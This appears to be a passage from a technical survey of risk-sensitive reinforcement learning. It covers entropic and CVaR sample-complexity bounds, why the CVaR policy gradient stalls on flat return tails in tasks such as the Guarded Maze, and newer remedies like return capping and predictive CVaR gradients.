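Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*, studied learning with a generative model, with rewards between 0 and 1 per step. In their hard problem, an action leads at random to one of two permanent states. One state pays 1 at every step and the other pays nothing, so the future is worth either 1/(1 − γ) or 0. The effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) thus takes the place of H. They proved that, up to constants and logarithms, every algorithm needs at least

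SA exp(|β|/(1 − γ)) / (ε²β²)

samples in the worst case, compared with SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) for risk-neutral learning.

Only one transition in the hard problem is random, so a static entropic objective would have nearly the same difficulty. The exponential data requirement therefore does not come from applying the risk measure repeatedly, even though the objective here is recursive. With recursive CVaR, by contrast, the exponential data requirement in online learning comes from taking a tail average at every step.

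Mortensen and Talebi analysed an algorithm that, like the one for recursive CVaR, plans in an estimated model. Their upper bound on the number of samples it needs contained exp(2|β|/(1 − γ)), with twice the exponent of the lower bound. In October 2026, Bahrami and colleagues proved an upper bound for the same algorithm with the smaller exponent, |β|/(1 − γ).

The improvement comes from a tighter bound on the sampling error. The algorithm has to estimate h, the average of exp(−βV) over next states, and take its logarithm, so the relevant error is the error in h divided by h. The value of h can be as small as m = exp(−β/(1 − γ)). The earlier proof used Hoeffding's inequality, which gives the same error bound however small h is, so the bound on the squared relative error could contain 1/m². Bahrami and colleagues instead used a variance bound of (1 − h)(h − m), which is small whenever h is small.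 The ratio of this bound to h² is at most about 1/(4m). The ratio reaches that level when failures have a probability of about m, and failures this rare also make the lower-bound problem hard.

### Working the numbers

The displayed lower bound leaves out a constant and a restriction on ε. The theorem has exp(|β|/(1 − γ)) − 3 where the displayed bound has only the exponential, so the theorem gives no information when |β| is at most (1 − γ) log 3, or about 0.011 at γ = 0.99. Dropping the 3 also makes the displayed bound grow without limit as β approaches zero. The theorem for learning a policy also requires ε to be below γ(1 − exp(−|β|/(1 − γ)))/(50|β|). At γ = 0.99, where values can reach 100, this limit is 0.198 for β = 0.1, 0.099 for β = 0.2 and 0.040 for β = 0.5.

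The table gives the bounds at γ = 0.99, omitting the common factor SA/ε², constants and logarithms. The bounds apply when ε is below 0.039, which satisfies the condition in every row. The risk-neutral figure is 10⁶.

| β | Lower bound | Lower bound relative to risk-neutral | Upper bound, October 2026 | Earlier upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.2 × 10⁶ | 2.2 | 2.2 × 10¹⁰ | 4.9 × 10¹⁴ |
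| 0.2 | 1.2 × 10¹⁰ | 12,000 | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ | 5.9 × 10²² |
| 0.5 | 2.1 × 10²² | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁴⁸ |

The upper bounds are for estimating the optimal values to within ε. The bounds for finding a policy within ε of the best are larger by a factor of S or 1/(1 − γ)², whichever is smaller. Even for estimating values, the October bound is larger than the lower bound by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 when γ = 0.99.

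The ratio of 2.2 at β = 0.1 is too small to support a conclusion, because the omitted constants could easily outweigh it. Below β ≈ 0.09, the entropic lower bound is smaller than the risk-neutral one. This reflects a weakness of the proof and does not show that slight risk aversion reduces the data needed. But at β = 0.2 constants cannot plausibly explain the gap, and at β = 0.5 no simulator could supply the data.

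### How much risk aversion the exponent represents

Mortensen and Talebi point out that the risk parameter β is tied to the reward range, so a value such as β = 0.2 means little unless that range is also given. Multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect on preferences as multiplying β by ten. The exponent |β|/(1 − γ) therefore measures risk aversion relative to the largest possible return.

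One measure of an agent's caution at a given exponent is the guaranteed return it values as much as a fair coin flip between 0 and 100. For a risk-neutral agent, that return is 50. The last column below shows the factor by which the October upper bound for small ε exceeds its β → 0 limit. This factor is (exp(c) + exp(−c) − 2)/c², where c = |β|/(1 − γ).

| c | β at γ = 0.99 | Certain return equal to the coin flip | Data relative to the limit β → 0 |
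|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 38 | 1.09 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 28 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 14 | 5.9 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 6.9 | 220 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 3.5 | 1.2 million |

An agent that values the coin flip at 38 is clearly risk-averse, but the guarantee requires only 9% more data for it than in the risk-neutral limit. That limit is itself about 100 times the best risk-neutral bound at γ = 0.99, so the column isolates the effect of β within one analysis. The million-fold increase applies to an agent that would accept 3.5 for certain in place of an even chance of 100.

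If the designer keeps c fixed by reducing β as the horizon grows, the exponential factor stays constant and the data requirement grows only polynomially with the effective horizon. This suits an operator who measures losses as a percentage of the total at stake. A firm that would go bankrupt after losing a particular sum has less room to reduce β, because a smaller β would make the agent less averse to that loss. If β stays fixed instead, doubling the effective horizon squares the exponential factor.

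### Large returns matter more than long episodes

In many tasks, the return cannot grow with every step. Essakine and Vernade therefore expressed their bounds in terms of G_max, the largest total reward that can occur in one episode. For episodes of H steps and small ε, their lower bound is of order

SAH exp(|β|G_max) / (β²ε²)

episodes. They also designed an algorithm, Entropic-BPI, which matches this bound for a risk-averse agent up to logarithms.

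Consider a robot that has 1,000 steps to finish a task and receives a reward of 1 only if it succeeds. At β = 0.1, a bound based on the number of steps would contain exp(100), or about 3 × 10⁴³. With G_max = 1, the factor is exp(0.1), or about 1.1. A vehicle that earns up to 1 for progress at every step gets no such relief. (The spread of possible returns is arguably an even better measure than the maximum. Adding a constant to every reward raises G_max but leaves the agent's choices and the difficulty of learning them unchanged.)

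The algorithm learns from whole episodes, so having to explore does not increase the exponent. The additional factor of H arises because the transition probabilities may differ at each step of the episode, which gives the agent more to learn. Unlike the discounted lower bound, this one reduces to the known risk-neutral requirement, here SAH³/ε² episodes, as β goes to zero.

In *Finite Time Analysis of Risk-Sensitive RL via Noisy Power Iteration*, Mirza, Murthy and colleagues (2026) studied tasks without episodes, where an agent learns from a single unbroken trajectory to minimise its long-run entropic cost per step. They proved that about 1/ε² samples suffice, up to constants that depend on the problem. This is compatible with the exponential lower bounds, which also contain 1/ε². One of the constants in their general theorem is a quantity raised to the power J − 1, where J is the number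 of steps after which the method's errors are certain to shrink. A system whose past affects it for a long time could therefore still require very many samples.

### Which problems are hard

The bounds contain |β| because risk-seeking agents also need more data. For them the weight is exp(|β|X), so a rare jackpot dominates the average just as a rare failure does for a cautious agent. At |β| = 0.2, a risk-seeking agent values a one in 485 million chance of winning 100 at about 3.5. The data requirement therefore comes from an objective that depends heavily on events the agent almost never sees, not from caution.

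The lower bounds also use a different problem for each β, with failures just rare enough to require the most samples. If the only bad outcome has a probability p well above exp(−βH), the earlier calculation gives about 1/(pβ²ε²) samples per action, with no exponential factor. At β = 0.2, a 5% chance of a crash requires about 500/ε² samples, compared with 3 × 10⁹/ε² in the hardest case. As in the worst-path problem, though, the agent can stop after so few samples only if other evidence rules out rarer crashes.

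Mortensen and Talebi tested their algorithm on RiverSwim, a standard test problem where an agent can collect a small reward nearby or swim against a current towards a larger one. They used eight states, γ = 0.95 and β values of 0, 1 and 1.25, and averaged the results over 1,000 runs. The agent needed more samples to reach a given accuracy as β increased, and many more at 1.25 than at 1. This supports the theory's prediction that the data requirement grows with β, but not the predicted size of that growth. The largest datasets held 100 samples for each state and action, while exp(|β|/(1 − γ)) is 485 million at β = 1, so the experiment used far less data than the theory's guarantees require.

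### Why a risk-averse policy gradient can still learn faster

Liu, Gupta and colleagues (2024) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Towards Efficient Risk-Sensitive Policy Gradient*. They studied REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method that runs a batch of episodes and then makes actions more or less likely according to the rewards that followed. Their risk-averse version maximises the average of −exp(−βX)/β, which has the same best policy as the entropic measure. They give an iteration count of order 1/ε² and argue that, for suitable β, this version can converge in fewer iterations than the risk-neutral one.

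Unlike the lower bounds, this count measures how many updates it takes until the gradient is no larger than ε, and a policy with a small gradient can still be far from the best. The 1/ε² rate also assumes that each update uses the exact gradient. When the method estimates the gradient from sampled episodes, the same formula generally contains terms of order 1/ε⁴. The exact gradient already gives every rare failure its correct weight, and obtaining that information from samples takes exponentially many of them.

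The value of ε is not comparable either, because this objective omits the logarithm. At β = 0.1, guaranteed returns of 90 and 100 differ by 10 under the entropic measure but by only 0.0008 under this objective.

The theoretical argument for a speed-up fails because it assumes that some β satisfies exp(y) < y, where y is |β| times the total discounted size of the rewards. No y satisfies this, since the ratio exp(y)/y is never below e ≈ 2.7. The paper mistakenly gives the ratio's minimum as β²e, which would be below 1 for small β. The evidence for faster learning is therefore experimental.

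In those experiments, mild risk aversion often helped. On CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, Liu and colleagues trained for 2,000 episodes, and β = 0.1 gave faster learning and higher returns than the risk-neutral version. In a robot navigation task, β = 0.5 and β = 1 did the same, while β = 5 slowed learning. In MiniGrid, a simple grid world, the gradient shrank faster at β = 0.1 and β = 0.5, but learning sped up little, and β = 10 made the learning curves oscillate. The β values are not comparable between tasks. In the navigation task, a robot that stays at distance 1 from its goal earns a discounted return of only about 0.49, so even β = 1 is mild there.

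Failures are more common in these tasks than in the hard problems. An untrained CartPole agent drops the pole in almost every episode, so it has many failures to learn from, and a policy that avoids them also has the highest average return. Giving failures more weight can then steady the updates without requiring rare data. Liu and colleagues compared learning curves by ordinary return, which a very rare failure would barely change. With β = 0.1 and returns of up to 100, failures that occur once in 22,000 episodes noticeably affect the entropic value, but a run of 2,000 episodes has about a 91% chance of containing none.

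## How standard CVaR policy gradients waste data and get stuck

The lower bounds for CVaR apply to every algorithm, but the CVaR policy gradient, the most popular way to optimise CVaR in reinforcement learning, has additional problems. It discards most of its trajectories at every update, and in some tasks it stops learning no matter how many more it collects.

### The estimator

A policy gradient method describes the policy by adjustable parameters, such as the weights of a neural network. It uses sampled episodes to estimate how a small change in the parameters would change the objective. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, derived such an estimator for CVaR. For N trajectories with returns R₁ to R_N, it is

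(1/(αN)) · Σ (R_i − q) G_i, summed over the trajectories with R_i ≤ q.

Here q is the α-quantile of the returns in the batch, an estimate of the VaR. G_i is the sum of the gradients of log π(a|s) over all steps of trajectory i, where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s. Moving the parameters along G_i makes the actions in that trajectory more likely.

The estimator subtracts q because the tail's boundary, q, moves when the policy changes. If f is the density of the return, α times the CVaR is the integral of z·f(z) up to q, and changing the policy parameters changes both f and q. The probability below q must stay equal to α, which determines how much the movement of q contributes. With this condition substituted, the gradient of α times the CVaR is the integral up to q of (z − q) times the gradient of f.

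The CVaR gradient is correct only if the VaR is subtracted from the returns, whereas the risk-neutral gradient stays unbiased whatever constant is subtracted. Without this subtraction, a batch of positive returns would make the actions in the worst trajectories more likely. Tamar and colleagues give an example in which the resulting error is arbitrarily large.

Since R_i − q is never positive, the estimator only discourages actions. A good action gains probability only when the alternatives lose it.

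### One update with 400 trajectories

With N = 400 and α = 0.05, the agent plays 400 episodes, sorts them by return and takes the 20th lowest return as q. If q is −40, a trajectory that returned −60 gets a weight of −20, and the trajectory at −40 gets a weight of zero. The method adds up the 20 weighted gradients, divides by 20 and uses the result to update the policy. It discards the other 380 trajectories and collects a new batch with the new policy.

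If the individual terms are of similar size, an average over 20 trajectories has 20 times the variance of one over 400, and its typical error is about 4.5 times as large. The agent would then need 8,000 episodes per update to match the precision a risk-neutral method gets from 400. Estimating q from the same batch also adds a bias of order 1/√N. The convergence theorem of Tamar and colleagues therefore requires batches that keep growing during training, although they can grow very slowly.

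Some of this inefficiency comes from the unavoidable factor of 1/α. But the 380 discarded trajectories also contain information about how the environment responds to actions. CVaR-UCBVI learns these responses from every transition and keeps the data for all later episodes, whereas the policy gradient doesn't use this information and starts again with each batch.

The estimator also assigns credit poorly. It gives every action in a trajectory the same weight, so an action near the end is penalized for earlier losses. In *Return Capping*, Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025) partly attribute the method's poor results to this. They also note that the method lacks a value function, a learned estimate of each state's expected return, which risk-neutral methods commonly use to reduce noise.

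### Flat tails

Suppose an agent chooses route A with probability 0.8 and route B otherwise, and α is 0.025. Trips on route A crash 5% of the time, so 4% of all trips crash and return −10. The worst 2.5% of trips are therefore all crashes, and CVaR is −10. CVaR stays at −10 if the agent reduces its use of route A to 70% or 60%, and starts to rise only below 50%. The exact gradient is therefore zero whenever the agent takes route A more than half the time, even though always taking route B would raise CVaR to 7.

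The estimator is also zero when the worst trajectories all have the same return. That return is then q, so R_i − q is zero for each of them. Every other trajectory has a return above q and does not count.

*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg et al., 2022) calls such a flat tail a tail barrier. The barrier has width b if the worst fraction b of outcomes all have the same return, so in the route example b is 0.04. The gradient vanishes when b is larger than α. This can easily happen in tasks with only a few possible returns, especially early in training, when many episodes fail in the same way.

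With a small batch, the agent may escape by chance. With 400 trips and α = 0.025, the method uses the worst 10, and about one batch in 25 contains fewer than 10 crashes. Then q is 7, each crash gets a weight of −17, and the update makes route A less likely. With 4,000 trips, the method uses the worst 100, and only about one batch in ten million contains fewer than 100 crashes. The larger batch makes escape less likely because it estimates the gradient more accurately, and the true gradient is zero.

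Tamar and colleagues assumed continuous returns, which rules out flat tails. They considered discrete rewards "of little importance in practice", since one can add a little random noise to the total reward. Noise does satisfy the theorem's condition, but the gradient it creates on a flat tail is proportional to the size of the noise. Very small noise therefore gives a very small gradient. (An optimiser that rescales its steps might amplify it.)

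They saw no problem in their own experiment, which used Tetris with discrete scores, α = 0.05 and 1,000 games per update. The final policy had a better CVaR but a lower average score than a risk-neutral one, partly because it avoided digging deep wells, which score highly if filled but raise the stack. It probably helped that a long game of Tetris can end with many different scores and that training started from a policy the risk-neutral method had already improved.

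### Blindness to success

Even without a flat tail, the agent learns nothing directly from its best episodes. A high return may come from luck or, as is often the case early in training, from a good decision. The estimator discards the trajectory either way. Greenberg and colleagues call this "blindness to success". On its own, it slows learning but doesn't stop it, because the agent can still improve by avoiding whatever produced the lowest returns.

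Combined with a flat tail wider than α, it causes a deadlock. The gradient is zero, so the policy does not change, and the next batch comes from the same distribution as the last. Greenberg and colleagues proved that the probability of escaping within n updates is at most

n · exp(−2N(b − α)²),

where b is again the width of the flat tail, not the shortfall threshold of the earlier sections.

The agent can escape only if it draws a batch in which fewer than αN trajectories fall in the flat tail, where the average is bN. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability of such a batch is at most exp(−2N(b − α)²). The policy doesn't change until one occurs, so this bound holds at every update, and the probability of escaping within n updates is at most n · exp(−2N(b − α)²).

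In their example, N is 400, α is 0.05, b is 0.25 and training lasts a million updates. A batch contains 100 flat-tail trajectories on average, and the agent needs a batch with fewer than 20 to escape. The exponential is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴, so the chance of escaping in a million updates is below 10⁻⁷. Doubling the batch size squares the exponential and lowers the bound to about 2 × 10⁻²². The bound is uninformative when b is only slightly larger than α, as in the route example, where escapes do happen.

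### The Guarded Maze

Greenberg and colleagues demonstrated the deadlock in a navigation task. An agent starts at a random point in the lower-left quarter of an 8 × 8 maze and moves left, right, up or down, with some noise in each movement. It observes only its own position. It loses 1 point per step, up to 32 points, and earns 16 points for reaching the target. The episode ends when the agent reaches the target or after 160 steps.

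The short path to the target crosses a guarded zone. In 20% of episodes, a guard is present and takes a random number of points, drawn from an exponential distribution with a mean of 32. An agent that crosses the zone therefore loses 6.4 points to the guard on average, which is less than it would lose by taking the extra steps on the long path. The table shows the test results of agents that learned each behaviour.

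| Behaviour | Mean return | CVaR, α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Short path | 4 | −63 |
| Long path | 2 | −7 |
| Never reaching the target or the guard | −32 | −32 |

An agent that optimises CVaR should take the long path, which scores only 2 points less on average. Greenberg and colleagues trained the CVaR policy gradient for 250 updates of 400 episodes each (100,000 in total). At the start, about 70% of episodes reached the target by the short path and about 10% by the long path. The agent soon learned to avoid the guarded zone, and the share of long-path episodes rose to as much as 50% around the 15th update. A batch could then contain about 200 examples of the right behaviour, but none was ever among the 20 trajectories that the optimiser received.

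This follows from the scoring. An episode that reaches the target without meeting the guard returns at least 16 − 32 = −16, so it ranks above any episode that returns −32. As long as at least 5% of the batch (20 of 400 episodes) returns −32 or less, q cannot rise above −32, and the update does not make wandering less likely.

After about 10 updates, the worst 20 episodes in most batches all returned exactly −32, so the gradient was zero. From then on, most of the change in the policy came from momentum. Adam, the optimiser, keeps a running average of past gradients and continues to move the policy when the current gradient is zero. The earlier gradients had pushed the agent towards wandering, so the momentum did not help. By the 30th batch, about 90% of episodes reached neither the target nor the guard, and the final agent had both a mean and a CVaR of −32.

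### Why larger batches and a warm start fail

The flat tail in the maze has a width of 0.9, which is far wider than α. In a batch of 400 episodes, about 360 fall in the tail, and the agent would need a batch where fewer than 20 do. A larger batch only makes this less likely, as the bound implies.

Another obvious remedy is a warm start, in which the agent first trains for the average return and then switches to CVaR. This removes the flat tail because the agent learns to reach the target. But the short path has the better average, so the agent learns to take it and almost stops trying the long path. After the switch, it may learn to avoid the guard, but by then it has no long-path episodes to learn from. Greenberg and colleagues found that even lowering the risk level gradually from 1 to 0.05 did not lead to the long path. Their full remedy also makes guards that impose large penalties more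 frequent during training.

A warm start is more promising when the risk-averse policy differs only slightly from the risk-neutral one. In Tetris, a cautious player still clears lines and mainly avoids deep wells. In the maze, however, the agent has to avoid the short path from the beginning.

### A data multiplier and a stall

Discarding 95% of the trajectories multiplies the data requirement by about 20, which an engineer with a fast simulator can meet by running the training 20 times as long. More data doesn't help an agent stuck on a flat tail, where the worst returns are all equal, because each new batch also gives a zero gradient.

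A stall is also hard to recognise because the gradient vanishes at a true optimum too. A policy that returns −32 in every episode looks stable and free of risk, so someone who didn't know that a CVaR of −7 was possible could easily mistake the stalled maze agent for a fully trained, very cautious one.

In their other two tasks, Greenberg and colleagues used α = 0.01, so each update used only 4 of 400 trajectories. In a driving game, the CVaR policy gradient ended with a worse CVaR than the risk-neutral agent. In a task of assigning servers to user requests, it learned a crude form of caution. The agent kept eight servers running at all times instead of adding them when demand surged, which happened about once in 72 episodes. The published comparisons imply that its cost in the worst 1% of episodes was about a third lower than the risk-neutral agent's, but its average cost was about 60% higher.

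### Distributional methods in the same maze

Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the whole distribution of returns for each state and action, so it does not have to discard trajectories. Greenberg and colleagues tested three versions of the distributional method QR-DQN in the Guarded Maze. The ordinary risk-neutral version had a mean of 3 and a CVaR of −73, similar to the risk-neutral policy gradient. A version that trained normally but chose actions by CVaR after training had a CVaR of −39. When CVaR was also used during training, the mean and CVaR were both −32, the same as for the CVaR policy gradient.

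They conclude that blindness to success also affects distributional methods. An agent that chooses actions by the lowest part of the return distribution can still miss a good strategy, and then collects little data about it. The identical score is consistent with this but does not prove it. In *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) also found that two distributional methods performed poorly in a lunar landing game and on simulated robots. They attribute this to the objective. Choosing the action with the best CVaR at each step does not generally produce the policy with the best static CVaR, so such an agent could miss the long path even with unlimited data.

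### Later tests of the baseline

Luo and colleagues also tested the CVaR policy gradient in a smaller maze, where the safe route took only 11 steps and a square with very noisy rewards replaced the guard. With α = 0.1 and 50 episodes per update, the method still failed because the gradient vanished. The method also failed to learn useful movement on two simulated robots, but it learned to balance a pendulum and keep it out of a region with noisy rewards.

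Mead and colleagues noticed a weakness in the original maze. The step penalty stops at 32 points, so never reaching the target has a better CVaR than taking the short path, and the stuck agent had at least found the second-best behaviour. They removed the limit, so that an agent wandering for a whole episode lost about 160 points, much worse than the short path's CVaR of about −54. None of their six runs with the CVaR policy gradient learned to reach the target. This is stronger evidence of a stall than the original result, because caution cannot explain why an agent would keep wandering instead of taking the short path.

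The table lists this result with those of their other tests and of the experiments that Luo and Delage published in 2026.

| Task | Test by | α | Result of the CVaR policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded Maze without the penalty limit | Mead and colleagues | 0.05 | No run reached the target |
| Betting game | Mead and colleagues | 0.2 | Learned to bet nothing, which was not optimal |
| Choosing roads for a vehicle | Mead and colleagues | 0.05 | Learned, but took much longer than newer methods |
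| Lunar landing | Mead and colleagues | 0.2 | Found no successful policy |
| Grid maze | Luo and Delage | 0.1 | Learned no reasonable policy |
| Lunar landing | Luo and Delage | 0.2 | Learned, but more slowly than the best newer methods |
| Balancing a pendulum | Luo and Delage | 0.2 | Learned slowly, but was strongly risk-averse |

Training stalls in the mazes, while in the road and pendulum tasks it is slow but does not stall. The two landing results disagree, but the tasks were not identical. Mead and colleagues added 70 points for landing on the risky side so that the risk-neutral and risk-averse policies would differ.

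All of these tests come from papers that propose a competing method, and some settings put the baseline at a disadvantage. Luo and Delage used 20 episodes per update, which leaves two trajectories at α = 0.1. If q is the second-lowest return, as in the original algorithm, the trajectory with that return has a weight of zero, so a single episode determines the update.

Mead and colleagues therefore also built a stronger baseline. It still discards all but the worst trajectories, but adds a value function and the update rule of PPO, a widely used policy gradient method that limits how far each update can change the policy. In the maze without the penalty limit, two of the baseline's six runs found the long path, one settled on the short path and three never reached the target. In a version of the maze with discrete positions and α = 0.2, the baseline consistently found the long path but needed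 about twice as many steps as return capping, their method, which keeps every trajectory.

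## Policy-gradient methods that use every trajectory

Between 2024 and 2026, researchers proposed four changes to the CVaR policy gradient that let the policy learn from good episodes as well as bad ones. Return capping limits how much a good episode can count. A mixture policy takes some of its behaviour from a risk-neutral agent. Predictive CVaR gradients weight each reward by the chance that the episode will end badly. The most recent method adds a second gradient based on quantiles. All four learn from ordinary episodes, so they don't need a simulator that can produce bad outcomes on demand.

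### Capping returns instead of discarding them

Mead and colleagues keep every trajectory but count any return above a cap C as exactly C. The agent maximises

E[min(R, C)],

where R is the return of an episode. With routes A and B from the earlier example and C = 7, a normal trip on route A counts as 7 instead of 10 and a crash still counts as −10. Route A then has a capped mean of 6.15, and route B has 7. The agent prefers route B, as it should for CVaR at α = 0.10.

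The cap has to be the VaR of the best policy, which here is 7. The proof takes three steps. For any policy,

E[min(R, C)] ≤ α · CVaR + (1 − α) · C,

because capping cannot raise the worst fraction α of returns, and each of the others counts for at most C. For the best policy, the two sides are equal, since its worst α of returns are already at or below C and the rest are at or above it. A policy that maximises the capped mean must do at least as well as the best policy on the left-hand side, so its CVaR on the right-hand side must be at least as high too.

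Luo and Delage point out that this is Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula with b held fixed. The capped return equals C minus the shortfall below C, so maximising the capped return minimises the shortfall.

Capping also removes the flat tail from the route example, where the agent took route A 80% of the time and the CVaR gradient at α = 0.025 was zero. With a cap of 7, the capped mean rises from 6.32 to 6.49 if the agent takes route A only 60% of the time, so the gradient points towards route B from the start.

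### Estimating the cap

The agent does not know the VaR of the best policy before it has found that policy. Mead and colleagues therefore let the cap follow the VaR of the current policy. After each update, the cap moves a fraction η of the way towards the VaR of the latest batch:

C ← C + η(VaR − C).

The experiments used η = 0.2 in the mazes and the betting game and larger values elsewhere. A small η keeps the cap from fluctuating when a batch contains few trajectories.

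This rule alone would make learning stall again. In the route example, the current VaR is −10, so the cap would also be −10 and every trip would count as −10 whatever the agent did. The method therefore also sets a minimum for the cap. If the designer chooses −9, a crash counts as slightly worse than a normal trip, which gives the agent a weak incentive to avoid route A. Once crashes make up less than 2.5% of trips, the VaR jumps to 7 and the cap starts to rise, first to −5.8 if η = 0.2.

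A minimum cap is safe as long as it does not exceed the VaR of the best policy. The CVaR of any known policy qualifies, because it cannot exceed the best policy's CVaR, which cannot exceed that policy's VaR. Mead and colleagues suggest taking the CVaR of a policy that does nothing, such as a gambler who never bets, and adding a small margin to avoid a flat tail. The margin removes the guarantee, but the cap can then be too high only if doing nothing is nearly optimal, and such a task hardly needs a learning agent.

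A cap above about 7.9 is too high, because route A then has the better capped mean and the agent goes back to the risk-neutral choice.

### Spreading the cap over the steps

The capped return is known only when the episode ends, which would make the reward signal sparse. Mead and colleagues instead pay the agent, at each step, the change in the capped running total. If R_t is the total after step t, the adjusted reward is

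min(R_t, C) − min(R_{t−1}, C).

For an episode of four steps and a cap of 7, this gives:

| Step | Reward | Running total | Capped total | Adjusted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| 3 | −6 | 3 | 3 | −4 |
| 4 | 10 | 13 | 7 | 4 |

The adjusted rewards add up to 7, the capped return. The loss of 6 at step 3 counts as only 4, because the first 2 points of it merely use up a surplus above the cap. (With a negative cap, the sum is the capped return minus C, and the constant makes no difference to the best policy.)

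The method can now credit each action with only the rewards that follow it and can learn a value function, so it can use standard risk-neutral algorithms such as PPO. But the adjusted reward depends on the running total of rewards, so Mead and colleagues add that total to the state. This also lets the agent base its actions on past rewards, for example by taking more risk after an early loss.

The method's efficiency gain must come from a cap that lies above the current VaR early in training, and from a value function that learns from all the trajectories. Keeping the good trajectories is not enough by itself. If the cap equals the VaR of the current batch, the agent can subtract that constant from every capped return and leave a risk-neutral gradient unbiased. Every trajectory above the VaR then has a weight of zero, and the others have the same weights as in the ordinary CVaR policy gradient,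 apart from a factor of α.

### Results for return capping

Mead and colleagues compared return capping with two baselines, the plain CVaR policy gradient and the stronger CVaR-PPO. They counted all environment steps, including those in trajectories the baselines discarded.

| Task | α | Return capping | CVaR-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded Maze, continuous | 0.05 | All 6 runs found the long path | 2 of 6 runs found it |
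| Guarded Maze, discrete | 0.2 | Found the long path in about half the steps | Found the long path |
| Betting game | 0.2 | Highest CVaR | Lower CVaR |
| Choosing roads | 0.05 | Learned about as fast as CVaR-PPO | 2 of 8 runs never reached the goal |
| Lunar landing | 0.2 | Landed well on the safe side | Landed on the safe side, but stayed overcautious |

In the continuous maze, return capping succeeded in six runs and CVaR-PPO in two, which is fairly convincing evidence that return capping is more reliable there, even with so few runs. If the two methods were equally reliable, a split of the eight successes at least this favourable to return capping would occur only about 3% of the time. On the road task, the two methods look similar in speed in the main published comparison, which leaves out the two failed CVaR-PPO runs. Those failures suggest that CVaR-PPO is less reliable on this task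 too.

The results depend on the minimum cap, though not always in the way the proof suggests. Setting it to the VaR of the best policy gave the worst results in both mazes, where runs settled on the short, risk-neutral path. The proof concerns the objective's global maximum, but gradient ascent can stop at a local maximum. Mead and colleagues think that a high cap rewards short routes from the start, so the agent learns the short path and stops exploring. With a cap close to the return of doing nothing, nearly every route to the target is rewarded equally, and the agent has time to discover the long one. In the betting game, all three minimum caps they tried beat the baselines, and on the road task the choice of cap made little difference.

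In lunar landing, a cap based on a do-nothing policy did not work consistently. Mead and colleagues instead based the cap on the CVaR of a trained risk-neutral policy, which took an extra 400,000 environment steps on top of a training run of 1.5 million. They plotted the result with and without counting these extra steps.

### Mixing in a risk-neutral policy

Luo and colleagues start from the observation that many tasks call for caution only in some states. A driver on an empty road can simply follow it, and needs to be careful mainly when other cars are near. Their policy combines two others:

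π(a|s) = w(s) π′(a|s) + (1 − w(s)) πⁿ(a|s).

In each state s, the agent uses an adjustable policy π′ with probability w(s) and a risk-neutral policy πⁿ otherwise. The CVaR policy gradient trains π′ and w on the worst trajectories of each batch. The method also stores every trajectory in a buffer and uses implicit Q-learning, an offline learning algorithm, to train πⁿ on this data to maximise the average return.

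The risk-neutral part, πⁿ, reaches the goal often enough to raise the lowest returns and make the tail of the return distribution less flat. It learns from all the data, but the risk-averse part still learns only from the worst fraction α of trajectories.

In the small maze, the mixture policy found the safe route, and w was high only near the start, where the safe and short routes diverge. Luo and colleagues supplied the risk-neutral policy for this task instead of learning it, so the comparison leaves out the data needed to learn it. In the other tasks, they learned both parts together. In lunar landing, the mixture agent reached about the same return as a risk-neutral one while landing more often on the side without noise. On two simulated robots, the mixture agent moved away from the noisy region, whereas the agent trained with the plain CVaR policy gradient stayed near the starting point.

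Two findings limit how widely the method applies. When Luo and colleagues trained the risk-neutral policy first and then froze it, the landing agent learned a poor risk-averse policy. They suspect that a risk-neutral agent collects too little data near the safe route for its network to choose sensible actions there. The assumption about caution can also fail. In Mead and colleagues' version of lunar landing, the risky side carries a bonus of 70 points, so the two policies call for opposite actions during the approach. Their mixture baseline ended up risk-neutral, but it used a previously trained risk-neutral policy, an approach Luo and colleagues had already found to work badly.

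### Predicting which episodes will end badly

The plain CVaR policy gradient uses an episode's data only if the episode finishes in the worst fraction α of returns, which is known only at the end. *Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization via Predictive CVaR Policy Gradient* (Kim and Min, 2024) instead weights the reward at each step. After step t, a learned model predicts the probability Q_t that the episode will finish in that worst fraction, and the method multiplies the reward r_t by Q_t. If Q_t is 40%, a reward of 5 counts as 2, whereas the plain method would count it as 5 or 0, depending on how the episode ended.

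The reweighting follows from the tower property. For a return with no probability concentrated at the VaR, α · CVaR is the expected return counted only over bad episodes, or E[1{bad} · Σ r_t]. For each reward separately, one can replace the indicator of a bad episode by its probability given everything observed up to that step, without changing the expectation. This gives

α · CVaR = E[Σ Q_t r_t],

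a sum over steps that a risk-neutral policy gradient can handle. The prediction needs only the next state and the distance between the running total and the VaR, provided the policy itself looks only at the current state. Training the model is then ordinary supervised learning, with finished episodes as the examples.

Each weighted reward has a smaller variance than its all-or-nothing version. Kim and Min do not prove the same for the whole gradient, because its terms are correlated, but they measured a reduction in a card game. The player draws random numbers between 0 and 4 and tries to stop before the total exceeds 21, because going over brings a penalty of about 30. At α = 0.1, the variance of the gradient at the risk-neutral solution was 33.7, against about 97 for the standard estimator. At the CVaR-optimal solution, it was 6.7 against about 25. The method therefore needs roughly a third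 of the episodes for the same precision. This gain is well below tenfold, even though the standard estimator discards 90% of its episodes.

The condition on the VaR matters in tasks with few possible returns. On route A at α = 0.10, the VaR is 10, so every trip has a return at or below it and Q_t is always 1. The reweighted objective is then the plain mean of 9, while the true value of α · CVaR is 0. Kim and Min bound this error by the size of the VaR times the probability of a return exactly equal to it, which gives a bound of 9.5 here. Flat tails can therefore make this method fail too, though for a different reason.

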